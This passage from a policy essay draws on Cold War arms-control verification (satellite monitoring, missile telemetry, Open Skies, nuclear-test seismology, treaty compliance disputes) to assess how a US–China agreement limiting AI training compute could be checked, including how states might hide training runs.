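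A limit on chips would be much more burdensome than the other remedies. It would restrict hospitals, banks and weather forecasters along with AI developers, and it would turn the example agreement, which only requires declarations, into one that restrains both economies. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a narrower version in which companies publish how they divide their compute, independent auditors check the figures, and companies then limit the share they use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

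Limiting only that share would spare ordinary customers, but companies could easily mislabel their work. A company might record an experiment as safety research, or train on the answers its model gave to customers and report the work as customer service. To catch this, auditors would need to see what the chips were doing. A cap on total chips is much cruder, but inspectors could check it by counting them.

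## How much can states check from outside?

Checking a limit on chips still requires someone to enter the buildings where the chips are kept and count them. SALT I, the 1972 agreement on missile launchers, was checked without inspections inside the other country. Each government used its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. Both governments would have run this equipment even without a treaty. But a state can blind a satellite, cover a submarine or scramble a radio signal, so the two sides had to agree to tolerate some of each other's spying.

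### The bargain of 1972

According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, "national technical means" was a euphemism, mostly for photographic satellites, which the United States and the Soviet Union had both flown for over a decade without discussing them in public. American satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules. The satellites were good at finding large construction projects, and in 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had added no new missile complexes in the past year.

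The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT I, both signed on 26 May 1972, contain the same three promises:

- Each side will check compliance with its own technical means, in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law.
- Neither side will interfere with the other's technical means when they operate in that way.
- Neither side will deliberately conceal things in ways that impede this checking, though nobody has to change current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

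Neither text mentions satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American ones, did not want the government to officially admit that they existed. American officials considered adding a statement that nobody would have to change how they used their satellites, but in February 1972 the Soviet delegation said the treaty's wording was enough. An American officer worried that without the statement, Moscow might later challenge the satellites, or listening stations in other countries.

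The clauses also left "interference" and "concealment" undefined. The Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1970, and it was unclear whether developing more would count as interference. The exemption for current practices could protect a country that already covered its shipyards. The American delegation therefore stated separately that the clauses mattered particularly for submarines in port or being fitted out.

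Satellites caught a major violation of the ABM Treaty, a radar near Krasnoyarsk. But they were much better at finding a site than at working out its purpose. During the talks, the National Reconnaissance Office kept trying to lower the negotiators' expectations. Soon after the signing, Lew Allen, a general who ran several satellite programs, warned that photographs would rarely expose a missile interceptor disguised as an anti-aircraft missile.

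### Missile tests in code

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, known as telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Anyone else who picks up these signals can work out the missile's launch weight, how long its engines burned and how many times it maneuvered to release a warhead. This information was important because SALT II counted warheads partly by what each type of missile had done in tests.

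SALT II (1979) allowed each side to encrypt telemetry from its missile tests except when doing so "impedes verification". The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the treaty never specified which data verification required, so the country running the test decided for itself. When American officials complained about encryption, a Soviet official asked which measurements they were missing, but a full answer would have revealed what American stations could intercept.

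A state can also hide missile test data without encrypting it. While Americans were debating SALT II, Robinson's *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported that the Soviet Union was developing missiles that recorded their measurements on tape and dropped the tape by parachute. Later, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank making a case against Moscow, claimed in *Violating SALT* that the Soviet Union had encrypted over 90 percent of the test data from the SS-25. The underlying dispute was whether the SS-25 was a second new missile, when SALT II allowed each side only one.

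START I (1991) replaced this vague rule with a duty to share test data. Each side had to broadcast the data without encryption or jamming, with a few exceptions, and then give the other side the tapes and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty's definition of telemetry, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes, included data "recorded for subsequent recovery", so neither side could evade the rule by dropping a tape by parachute.

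New START (2010) cut the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year. The *New START Annex on Telemetry* let a country use any method to hide the signals from launches whose data it did not plan to share. The treaty did not limit the weight a missile could carry, and it counted the warheads actually loaded instead of those tested, so the data were no longer needed to verify compliance.

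An AI agreement could copy the exchange of data but not the ban on encryption. Missile engineers could broadcast their measurements unencrypted with little risk of theft, but AI companies encrypt traffic to protect customers and model weights, so a ban would help thieves as much as inspectors. The example agreement would be better if it listed the records each side owes, such as a site's hourly power use, instead of forbidding any secrecy that "impedes verification".

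### Bombers in the open

Some treaties also required the host to make weapons easier to photograph. Under START I, each side could ask the other seven times a year to display mobile missile launchers and heavy bombers in the open at bases the requesting side chose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). These requests partly made up for an exemption that let both sides keep weapons under weather shelters and use camouflage at missile bases.

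Both sides also left destroyed weapons outdoors for a time. In Arizona, the US Air Force cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces where Russian satellites could see them.

A data center can't display its chips outdoors for satellites to see, but the host could run the site at a stated power level while a satellite with a heat sensor passed overhead. The inspector could then compare the heat with the declared power and use the result to improve estimates for other sites. This would interrupt customers' work, so inspectors could probably request it only a few times a year.

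### Open Skies

In the 1970s few governments had reconnaissance satellites, so most had to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to show them. The Open Skies Treaty later let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as spying. NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect ten years later and eventually had 34 members.

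Each member had to accept a quota of flights based roughly on its size. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. A country could make as many flights as it had to accept.

The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and handed over its flight plan when it landed. The host had about a day to study the plan and could object on grounds of air safety, but not because the route crossed a military base. Host officials flew on board, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft.

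Under the Open Skies Treaty, experts from other member states examined an aircraft's sensors before it could make observation flights. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 cm, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The limits were 50 cm for infrared sensors and 3 meters for radar. The observing and observed countries both kept copies of the images, and any other member could buy a set.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020, but they argued about where the aircraft could go. Russia barred flights within 10 km of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognizes as states. It also limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km after a long Polish flight there in 2014, which it said had disrupted air traffic. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii. In September 2019, Russia blocked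 part of an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise.

The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing these restrictions. It also accused Russia of using the images to choose civilian targets. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The treaty still applies to the other members.

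For the United States, the flights added little to what its satellites already showed. Smaller members gained images they had taken themselves, with sensors Russia had accepted, and could show them to other governments without exposing a secret satellite. Today anyone can buy satellite images at about the same resolution, but the seller, or the government that licenses it, can withhold them.

### What a satellite sees at a data center

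Large AI data centers are as hard to hide as missile silos. Satellite images show construction, substations, power lines and rows of cooling units. Since 2025, Epoch AI has used such images, together with building permits and company statements, to track the largest sites. It can estimate a site's power from the type and number of cooling units and the size of their fans, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

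Aircraft can add detail. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, published aerial photographs of a data center in Memphis belonging to the AI company xAI. They showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images showed that at least 33 were hot. The images were good evidence of how much generating equipment xAI was running, but they did not show what its chips were computing.

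Even the amount of computing at a site is hard to estimate from outside. Analysts might put the site's power at 100 megawatts when the true figure could be half or double that. They also might not know whether it contains H100s, which draw about a kilowatt each with cooling, or newer chips that do twice as much work for the same power.

| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
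| Computing capacity | 50,000 H100 equivalents | 400,000 H100 equivalents |
| Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | 58 days | 7 days |

The analysts would know that the site had to be declared under the example agreement, but their estimate of its capacity could vary eightfold. At a site of about 10 megawatts, an eightfold range would leave them unsure whether the site rule applied. The building might also be half empty. Cooling equipment shows how much power a site is ready to use, not how many chips have arrived.

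Satellites gave plenty of warning of new missile silos, but they may give less of new data centers. In 2024, xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, inside an empty factory. Monthly satellite images would have shown the new power and cooling equipment, but there was no large new building to give earlier warning.

Outside researchers also rely on documents to interpret what they see. An American building permit may list the owner and the planned power supply, while comparable Chinese records are harder for foreigners to obtain. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right for the rule on training runs. Images are more useful for the site rule, because inspectors can use them to decide which buildings to ask about.

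### A non-interference clause for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, all ten clauses against interfering with technical means of monitoring and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting such monitoring would be new. The finding holds only for the 33 treaties in their data, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both kinds of clause. The bilateral treaties are still the closer precedent for a US–China agreement.

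In plain words, a clause for the example agreement might read:

1. Each government may observe the other's data centers from space and from outside its territory.
2. Neither will jam, blind or damage the satellites that do this, or stop companies from selling images of large data centers.
3. Neither will disguise cooling equipment, substations or power lines, or build fake ones. Ordinary roofs and walls are allowed.
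4. Each will supply the power and shipping records listed in an annex, and will not falsify them.
5. Encrypting data and fixing security flaws never count as interference or concealment.

The third promise needs a fixed starting point. The 1972 treaties exempted "current" practices, but data center designs change so quickly that the two governments would have to agree on a date and keep photographs of typical sites from that time. Otherwise a host could put all its cooling equipment indoors and claim that this was its current practice.

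The fourth promise goes beyond non-interference. Because the host controls these records, inspectors would need to compare them with evidence it can't alter. They could check power records against thermal images, and import records against other countries' reported exports.

The fifth promise is needed because of hacking. Baker and colleagues include cyber operations among the intelligence activities that could help check every part of an AI agreement. An agency that broke into a data center's management software might see which jobs were running and how many chips each one used, which satellites can't show. But the same access might let the agency copy the model's weights, corrupt the training run or turn off the cooling. A host that discovered the intruder could not tell what the intruder intended to do.

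Protecting access gained by hacking, as the 1972 treaties protected satellites, would be absurd. The host would have to leave a known security flaw open, and criminals or a third country could use it too. Copying the 1972 wording would not settle whether such access is protected, because that wording covers only monitoring consistent with international law, and governments disagree about when hacking for intelligence breaks that law.

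Attitudes to spying can change. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, says that aerial reconnaissance once caused at least as much outrage as hacking does now. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but in 1972 it agreed not to interfere with American satellites. Hacking, however, can also be used to shut down the site being watched, which satellite photography can't do.

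The two governments could more realistically ban sabotage of data centers and monitoring instruments while leaving each other free to spy and to expel spies. Hacking might then give one side private grounds for suspicion, but like other secret intelligence, the stolen files would be poor public proof because the host could call them fake.

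## Could a secret training run be detected as a secret nuclear test is?

Satellites can show where a large data center is, but not when it starts training a model. An underground nuclear test is easier to detect from outside because its vibrations travel through the ground across borders, whether or not the host country cooperates. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on this. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a large enough explosion even at a place nobody was watching.

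### From a tremor to a suspected test

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) divides monitoring for nuclear tests into detecting an event, locating it and identifying what it was.

To detect an event, a computer compares the ground's recent movement with its average over a longer period, and logs a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometers. Adding their recordings strengthens a real signal and cancels much of the noise. In principle, an array of 16 can detect a signal a quarter the size of the smallest that one instrument can detect, though the gain is smaller in practice (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

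Software locates the event by finding a single place and time that would explain when the waves reached each station. The shape of the signal then helps show whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compression waves, while in an earthquake rock slides past rock, which produces stronger sideways waves. Depth also helps, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

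The treaty leaves verification to its member governments, which make the final judgment about an event. The CTBTO supplies them with monitoring data and filters out events that are clearly earthquakes. The United States has better sensors of its own, but the National Research Council points out that secrecy limits their use in diplomacy, whereas every member can examine the data from the CTBTO's network.

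The finished network will have 337 facilities. The numbers below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Facilities | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | 155 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Underwater sound stations | 11 | 11 | Explosions in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
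| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | Closer analysis of radioactive samples |

Of these sensors, only the radionuclide stations and laboratories can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The method is older than the treaty; the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 through routine air sampling over the Pacific, according to the National Academies. After an underground test, the best evidence is xenon, a gas that can seep through cracks in the rock but may reach a station late or not at all. Xenon from North Korea's 2013 test took 55 days to reach a station in Japan, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

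An on-site inspection could settle doubtful cases, but nobody can use the test-ban treaty's inspections until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine haven't ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia. Even once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The CTBTO is still preparing for inspections, and in October and November 2026 about 250 experts practiced one in Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026).

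### How large a test has to be

Seismologists describe the size of an event by its magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times as large. For a nuclear test packed tightly into hard rock, the magnitude is roughly

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

| Explosion | Calculation | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 | 6.1 |
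| 1 kiloton | 4.45 + 0 | 4.45 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.45 − 0.75 × 0.30 | 4.2 |
| 1 kiloton, muffled to look like one-seventieth of that | 4.45 − 0.75 × 1.85 | 3.1 |

The 500-tonne row shows the network's detection threshold, the smallest explosion it can reliably find. That figure is approximate (CTBTO, 2026), and the threshold varies by location. In the part of Asia that includes China's test site, Kitov estimates that the network's catalog of events is complete down to about magnitude 4.0, which the formula converts to 250 tonnes.

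The first two explosions in the table would therefore stand out. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, with magnitudes from about 4.1 to 6.1. This is partly why Baker found no known major failure in test-ban monitoring. But North Korea announced each test, so the record is little evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

Such a state could set off the device in a large underground cavity. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock, but in a big enough cavity the pressure spreads out so much that the walls flex and spring back, which produces far weaker seismic waves. An American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 reduced the waves about seventyfold. The table's figures are based on a seventyfold cut in apparent yield. If the waves are 70 times smaller instead, the magnitude falls further, to about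 2.6.

To muffle a 1-kiloton test in salt, a state would need a cavity about 25 meters in radius at a depth of 1 km, according to the National Research Council. That means removing some 65,000 cubic meters of salt without anyone noticing. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 meters and adds that gas could escape through cracks in hard rock and expose the test. An ordinary tunnel is easier to dig but weakens the signal only by a factor of five to ten. A state could also hide a test among the blasts at a busy mine. An expert panel concluded in 2002 that muffling a test or hiding it among mine blasts would be difficult and would carry a significant risk of detection, except at very low yields.

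### The disputed event of June 2020

The United States now accuses China of testing at very low yields. On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, alleged that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day, saying its network had found no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Lop Nur test site, about 720 km away. He called it "a singular explosion" and said China had muffled it, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China denies any such test. The CTBTO (2026) then reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said it couldn't determine their cause from this data alone. Its estimated positions for the two are nearly 60 km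 apart.

By the hard-rock formula, a magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about 5 tonnes, or about 380 tonnes if China muffled the test seventyfold. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organization, told NPR that the yield could be tens of tons if the test was unmuffled, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it took place in a cavity. Estimates based on a weak signal from one station can be expected to differ this much. Dando thought the mix of waves fitted an explosion but could not rule out a natural event. Satellite images didn't resolve the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

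Kitov searched the data again with a more sensitive method, which compares new recordings with those of known events nearby and can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The search found 30 possible events in the region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had yet reviewed them. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. A more sensitive search also finds more harmless events that somebody has to explain.

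The United States is trying to improve its detection of muffled tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground for this purpose, according to *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026). Because it knows what it set off, it can compare that with what its sensors record.

### Three inspections or seven

Ambiguous events also helped to defeat an earlier attempt at a complete test ban. Seismologists couldn't always tell a test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some doubtful sites, and the Soviet government saw those visits as a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States asked for seven.

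Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept; neither came from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 events a year were ambiguous and one was a real test. Inspectors who chose events at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 14 percent chance with seven. They could do better by picking the most suspicious events, but better seismometers would have helped more than four extra visits because they would have shortened the list of ambiguous events.

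The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground.

### The wrong rock

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the analyst Michael Krepon recalls that the Senate still had not approved the treaty in the 1980s, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit several times.

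Part of the evidence came from comparing Soviet tests with American ones in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a test's seismic energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan.

Suppose that Nevada readings run 0.35 of a magnitude lower, so that the formula there starts at 4.10 instead of 4.45. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would calculate:

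- log₁₀(yield) = (6.08 − 4.10) ÷ 0.75 = 2.64
- yield ≈ 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit

American analysts corrected for the difference, so their actual errors were smaller than this, but they disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested their methods together. Each exploded a bomb at its own site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September, while the other's scientists measured it. Besides seismometers, the scientists used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. That estimate didn't depend on the rock hundreds of kilometers away. New verification rules followed in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

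Quickly improving relations between the two countries also contributed, but the experiments gave both sides measurements of the same explosions to argue from. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification of the 1974 treaty, concludes that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political later (Hafemeister, in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

The monitoring network has a similar history. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs worked out how to share and combine their countries' data. They ran three large trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated a complete ban, they could adopt a system scientists had already tested. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, but notes that the process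 took two decades.

### How strong is the signal from a training run?

A data center's closest equivalent to a seismic wave is its electricity use, along with the heat it gives off. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, network equipment and cooling, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts at full load, somewhat above the round figure of one kilowatt used in the earlier estimates. A run at the threshold of the example agreement takes 2.9 million chip-days, so it uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 9,000 American homes use in a year.

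The host can't reduce that total much without better chips or methods, but it can decide how to spread it out.

| How the host arranges the run | Power at each site | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at one site | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 chips at one site | 14 megawatts | 290 days |
| 9,000 chips at each of 11 sites | 12.6 megawatts | 29 days |
| 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |

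A conventional large data center draws perhaps 10 to 25 megawatts, so the second and third arrangements would look ordinary from outside, and the fourth would look small. A 140-megawatt load would be conspicuous at some sites, but not on a campus that draws a gigawatt. There it is 14 percent of the load, and the owner could make room for it by turning away some customers.

A state can test a smaller bomb, but it can't spread one test over ten months or 100 places, as a developer could with a training run.

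### What it costs to spread a run out

Training over a longer period mainly delays the result, though that delay may matter a great deal in a race. Splitting the run across several sites is technically harder, because distance slows the constant exchange of data between chips.

Spreading a training run across distant sites has been getting easier. Companies already train leading models across several data centers joined by fast fiber, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that needs much less communication because each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing what it has learned. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the largest model had only 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model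 with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States.

At 83 percent, the eleven-site run would take 35 days instead of 29 and use about a fifth more electricity, but the host would cut the signal at each site elevenfold. That is a far better trade-off than digging a cavity to muffle a nuclear test. But Prime Intellect's run used only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Nobody has published a comparable measurement at 10²⁶, so Harack and colleagues' assumption that such runs will become practical is still untested at that scale.

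Low-communication methods also hide the link between sites. Suppose the sites exchange a full copy of a 2-terabyte model at every 20-second training step. They need a connection of 800 gigabits per second, which an inspector might notice. If they exchange copies 500 times less often, the average falls to 1.6 gigabits per second, which is unremarkable traffic for a data center.

### Why a training run is harder to recognize

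A muffled nuclear test and a scattered training run both give off faint signals, but the test is easier to identify once someone notices the signal. Seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake, and radioactive xenon can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Training has no equivalent of xenon, because other computing uses the same electricity and gives off the same heat.

A large training run shows up in a site's power demand. Thousands of chips compute in step and then pause together to exchange data, so demand can jump by tens of megawatts within seconds. Answering customers' questions produces a different pattern, which tends to follow the working day. An instrument on the power line might be able to tell the two apart.

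But these jumps strain the grid, and operators have good commercial reasons to smooth them with batteries or filler work. A host could therefore weaken its signal without doing anything suspicious. The pattern also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, so the chips spend much of their time doing the same work as when they serve customers.

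A data center's owner can also schedule real customers' work around a secret training run so that total power demand hardly changes, whereas a government can't arrange earthquakes to hide a nuclear test, and mine blasting helps only near a mine. Seismic waves from a test reach other countries without the host's cooperation, but detailed power data has to come from a meter that the host has allowed.

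Timing is another problem. Seismic stations report a nuclear test within minutes, and other governments still learn something from a test when they find out about it afterwards. If analysts need a month of power data to distinguish a threshold run from other work, a 100,000-chip site will have finished the run by then.

A worldwide network to detect undeclared training therefore looks unrealistic. Power measurements could be much more useful for checking the owner's account of a declared site, but inspectors would first need to know what power readings a given workload should produce. Baker and colleagues list predicting those readings from a description of the workload and hardware as an unsolved research problem.

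### Calibration experiments for AI

Experiments like those of 1988 could supply much of the missing knowledge. The first thing to measure is the link between electricity and operations. For H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, including cooling, it is roughly

operations = 10¹⁸ × kilowatt-hours

An inspector who used this formula everywhere would repeat the Nevada mistake. Suppose a site has 49 million unexplained kilowatt-hours. The formula gives about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. If the site has newer chips that do twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the true figure is 10²⁶. The inspector would then take an illegal run for a legal one, whereas the error in the 1980s made a legal test look illegal. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure each type of chip with several kinds of training, and repeat the measurements for each new generation.

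The next step would be to measure the detection threshold and the rate of false alarms. A cooperating company could run a mixture of training, customer service and scientific simulation without telling the analysts which was which. If the analysts recognized the training run in all 29 of 29 trials, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least nine in ten runs of that kind. With runs of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold, each trial would take 10,000 chips about three days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $1.4 million, or about $40 million for all 29. Researchers could save money by attaching instruments to runs that companies already planned, which would also show whether the results hold at full size.

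A second team should then try to hide the runs by smoothing the power, slowing the chips or splitting the work between sites. The trials would show how much each trick weakens the signal and burdens the host, as the explosion in the Mississippi salt dome did for muffling. Daley also wants the testers to measure how quickly a system gives warning.

All of this work can start before there is a treaty. Daley suggests that it could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises, in short cycles that researchers revise as the technology changes. An American environmental group set a precedent in 1986, two years before the official experiments, when it arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site. American and Chinese researchers could start with something less sensitive, such as training the same openly published model in each country and comparing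 their meter readings.

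## Why did verified treaties end?

With good instruments, a government can detect that something is wrong at another country's site, but it must then establish that this is a violation and decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about the problem of how to respond in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" In three later disputes between Washington and Moscow, detection was the easiest step.

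| Dispute | Detecting it | Agreeing that it was a violation | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | American satellites found it in 1983 | Moscow admitted it in 1989 | Washington kept the treaty and pressed for the radar's removal |
| 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | Washington raised it in 2013 | Russia has never agreed | Washington left the treaty in 2019 |
| Refused inspections (New START) | Obvious, since Russia refused openly in 2022 | Russia blamed the United States | Washington withheld its own data, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

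### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptor missiles, and it takes years to build, so the rule would give each side early notice if the other began preparing a nationwide missile defense.

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its new radars in Greenland and Britain.

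In 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress tour the unfinished radar. They doubted that it could guide interceptors, but its location and the direction it faced broke the rule whatever its purpose. The Soviet Union soon stopped construction. Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle it without conditions. The next month the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar had been a violation. Later Soviet accounts suggest that Moscow chose the site to save money, because building on permafrost at a legal site farther north would have cost much more.

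Detection had taken months, but agreement took six years, during which the Soviet leadership changed and the American evidence hardly did. The ABM Treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defenses that the treaty banned.

### A missile of disputed range

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 km, but both sides could test sea-launched missiles of any range from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described in 2018 how Russia had used this exception. It first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a truck. Either test alone might have passed as legal, but together they let Russia develop a long-range missile that a truck could launch.

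The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as scheduled. They might not have helped much anyway, because inspectors visited listed missile sites and factory gates, not test ranges.

The United States raised concerns about the missile privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States named it in 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its maximum range was 480 km. In January 2019, Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

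Russia countered that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that target missiles used in American tests had banned ranges, and that armed drones counted as cruise missiles. The first accusation had some technical basis. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. But the test didn't prove that the launchers in Romania could fire one, and American officials said they could not.

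The evidence against the 9M729 is stronger. NATO governments endorsed the American finding in 2018, though much of the intelligence remains secret. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If they are right, Russia's stated range of 480 km was false.

### New START without inspectors

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department still found Russia in compliance that June, and that an American envoy called this the only positive finding in the department's forthcoming arms control report. When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia refused, saying its own inspectors had trouble getting access to American sites.

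The two governments planned to discuss this in Cairo that November. The day before the meeting, Russia postponed it because of a decision made "at the political level", as Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts. The treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia wouldn't reschedule. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaching New START for the first time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

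President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, arguing that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while the West was seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile-test measurements, and the United States then did the same. The State Department called the suspension invalid because it rested on an American breach that had never happened, according to a text quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

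Russia said it would still respect the limits, including the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. American officials had only satellites and other intelligence to check this. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that they saw no large-scale activity above the limits, but judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

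New START remained in force after the suspension and expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty ran for ten years with one possible extension of five, which the two presidents had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

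### What is left

For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Days later, according to RFE/RL, American official Christopher Yeaw denied that the two sides had any such understanding. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers that highly unlikely.

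Talks have not begun either. In September a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). However, President Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening.

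Any new agreement may have to do without inspectors for some time. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use satellites to count one another's missile launchers and bombers. This would be similar to the system of 1972, but the satellites would have better cameras.

### What the commissions could settle

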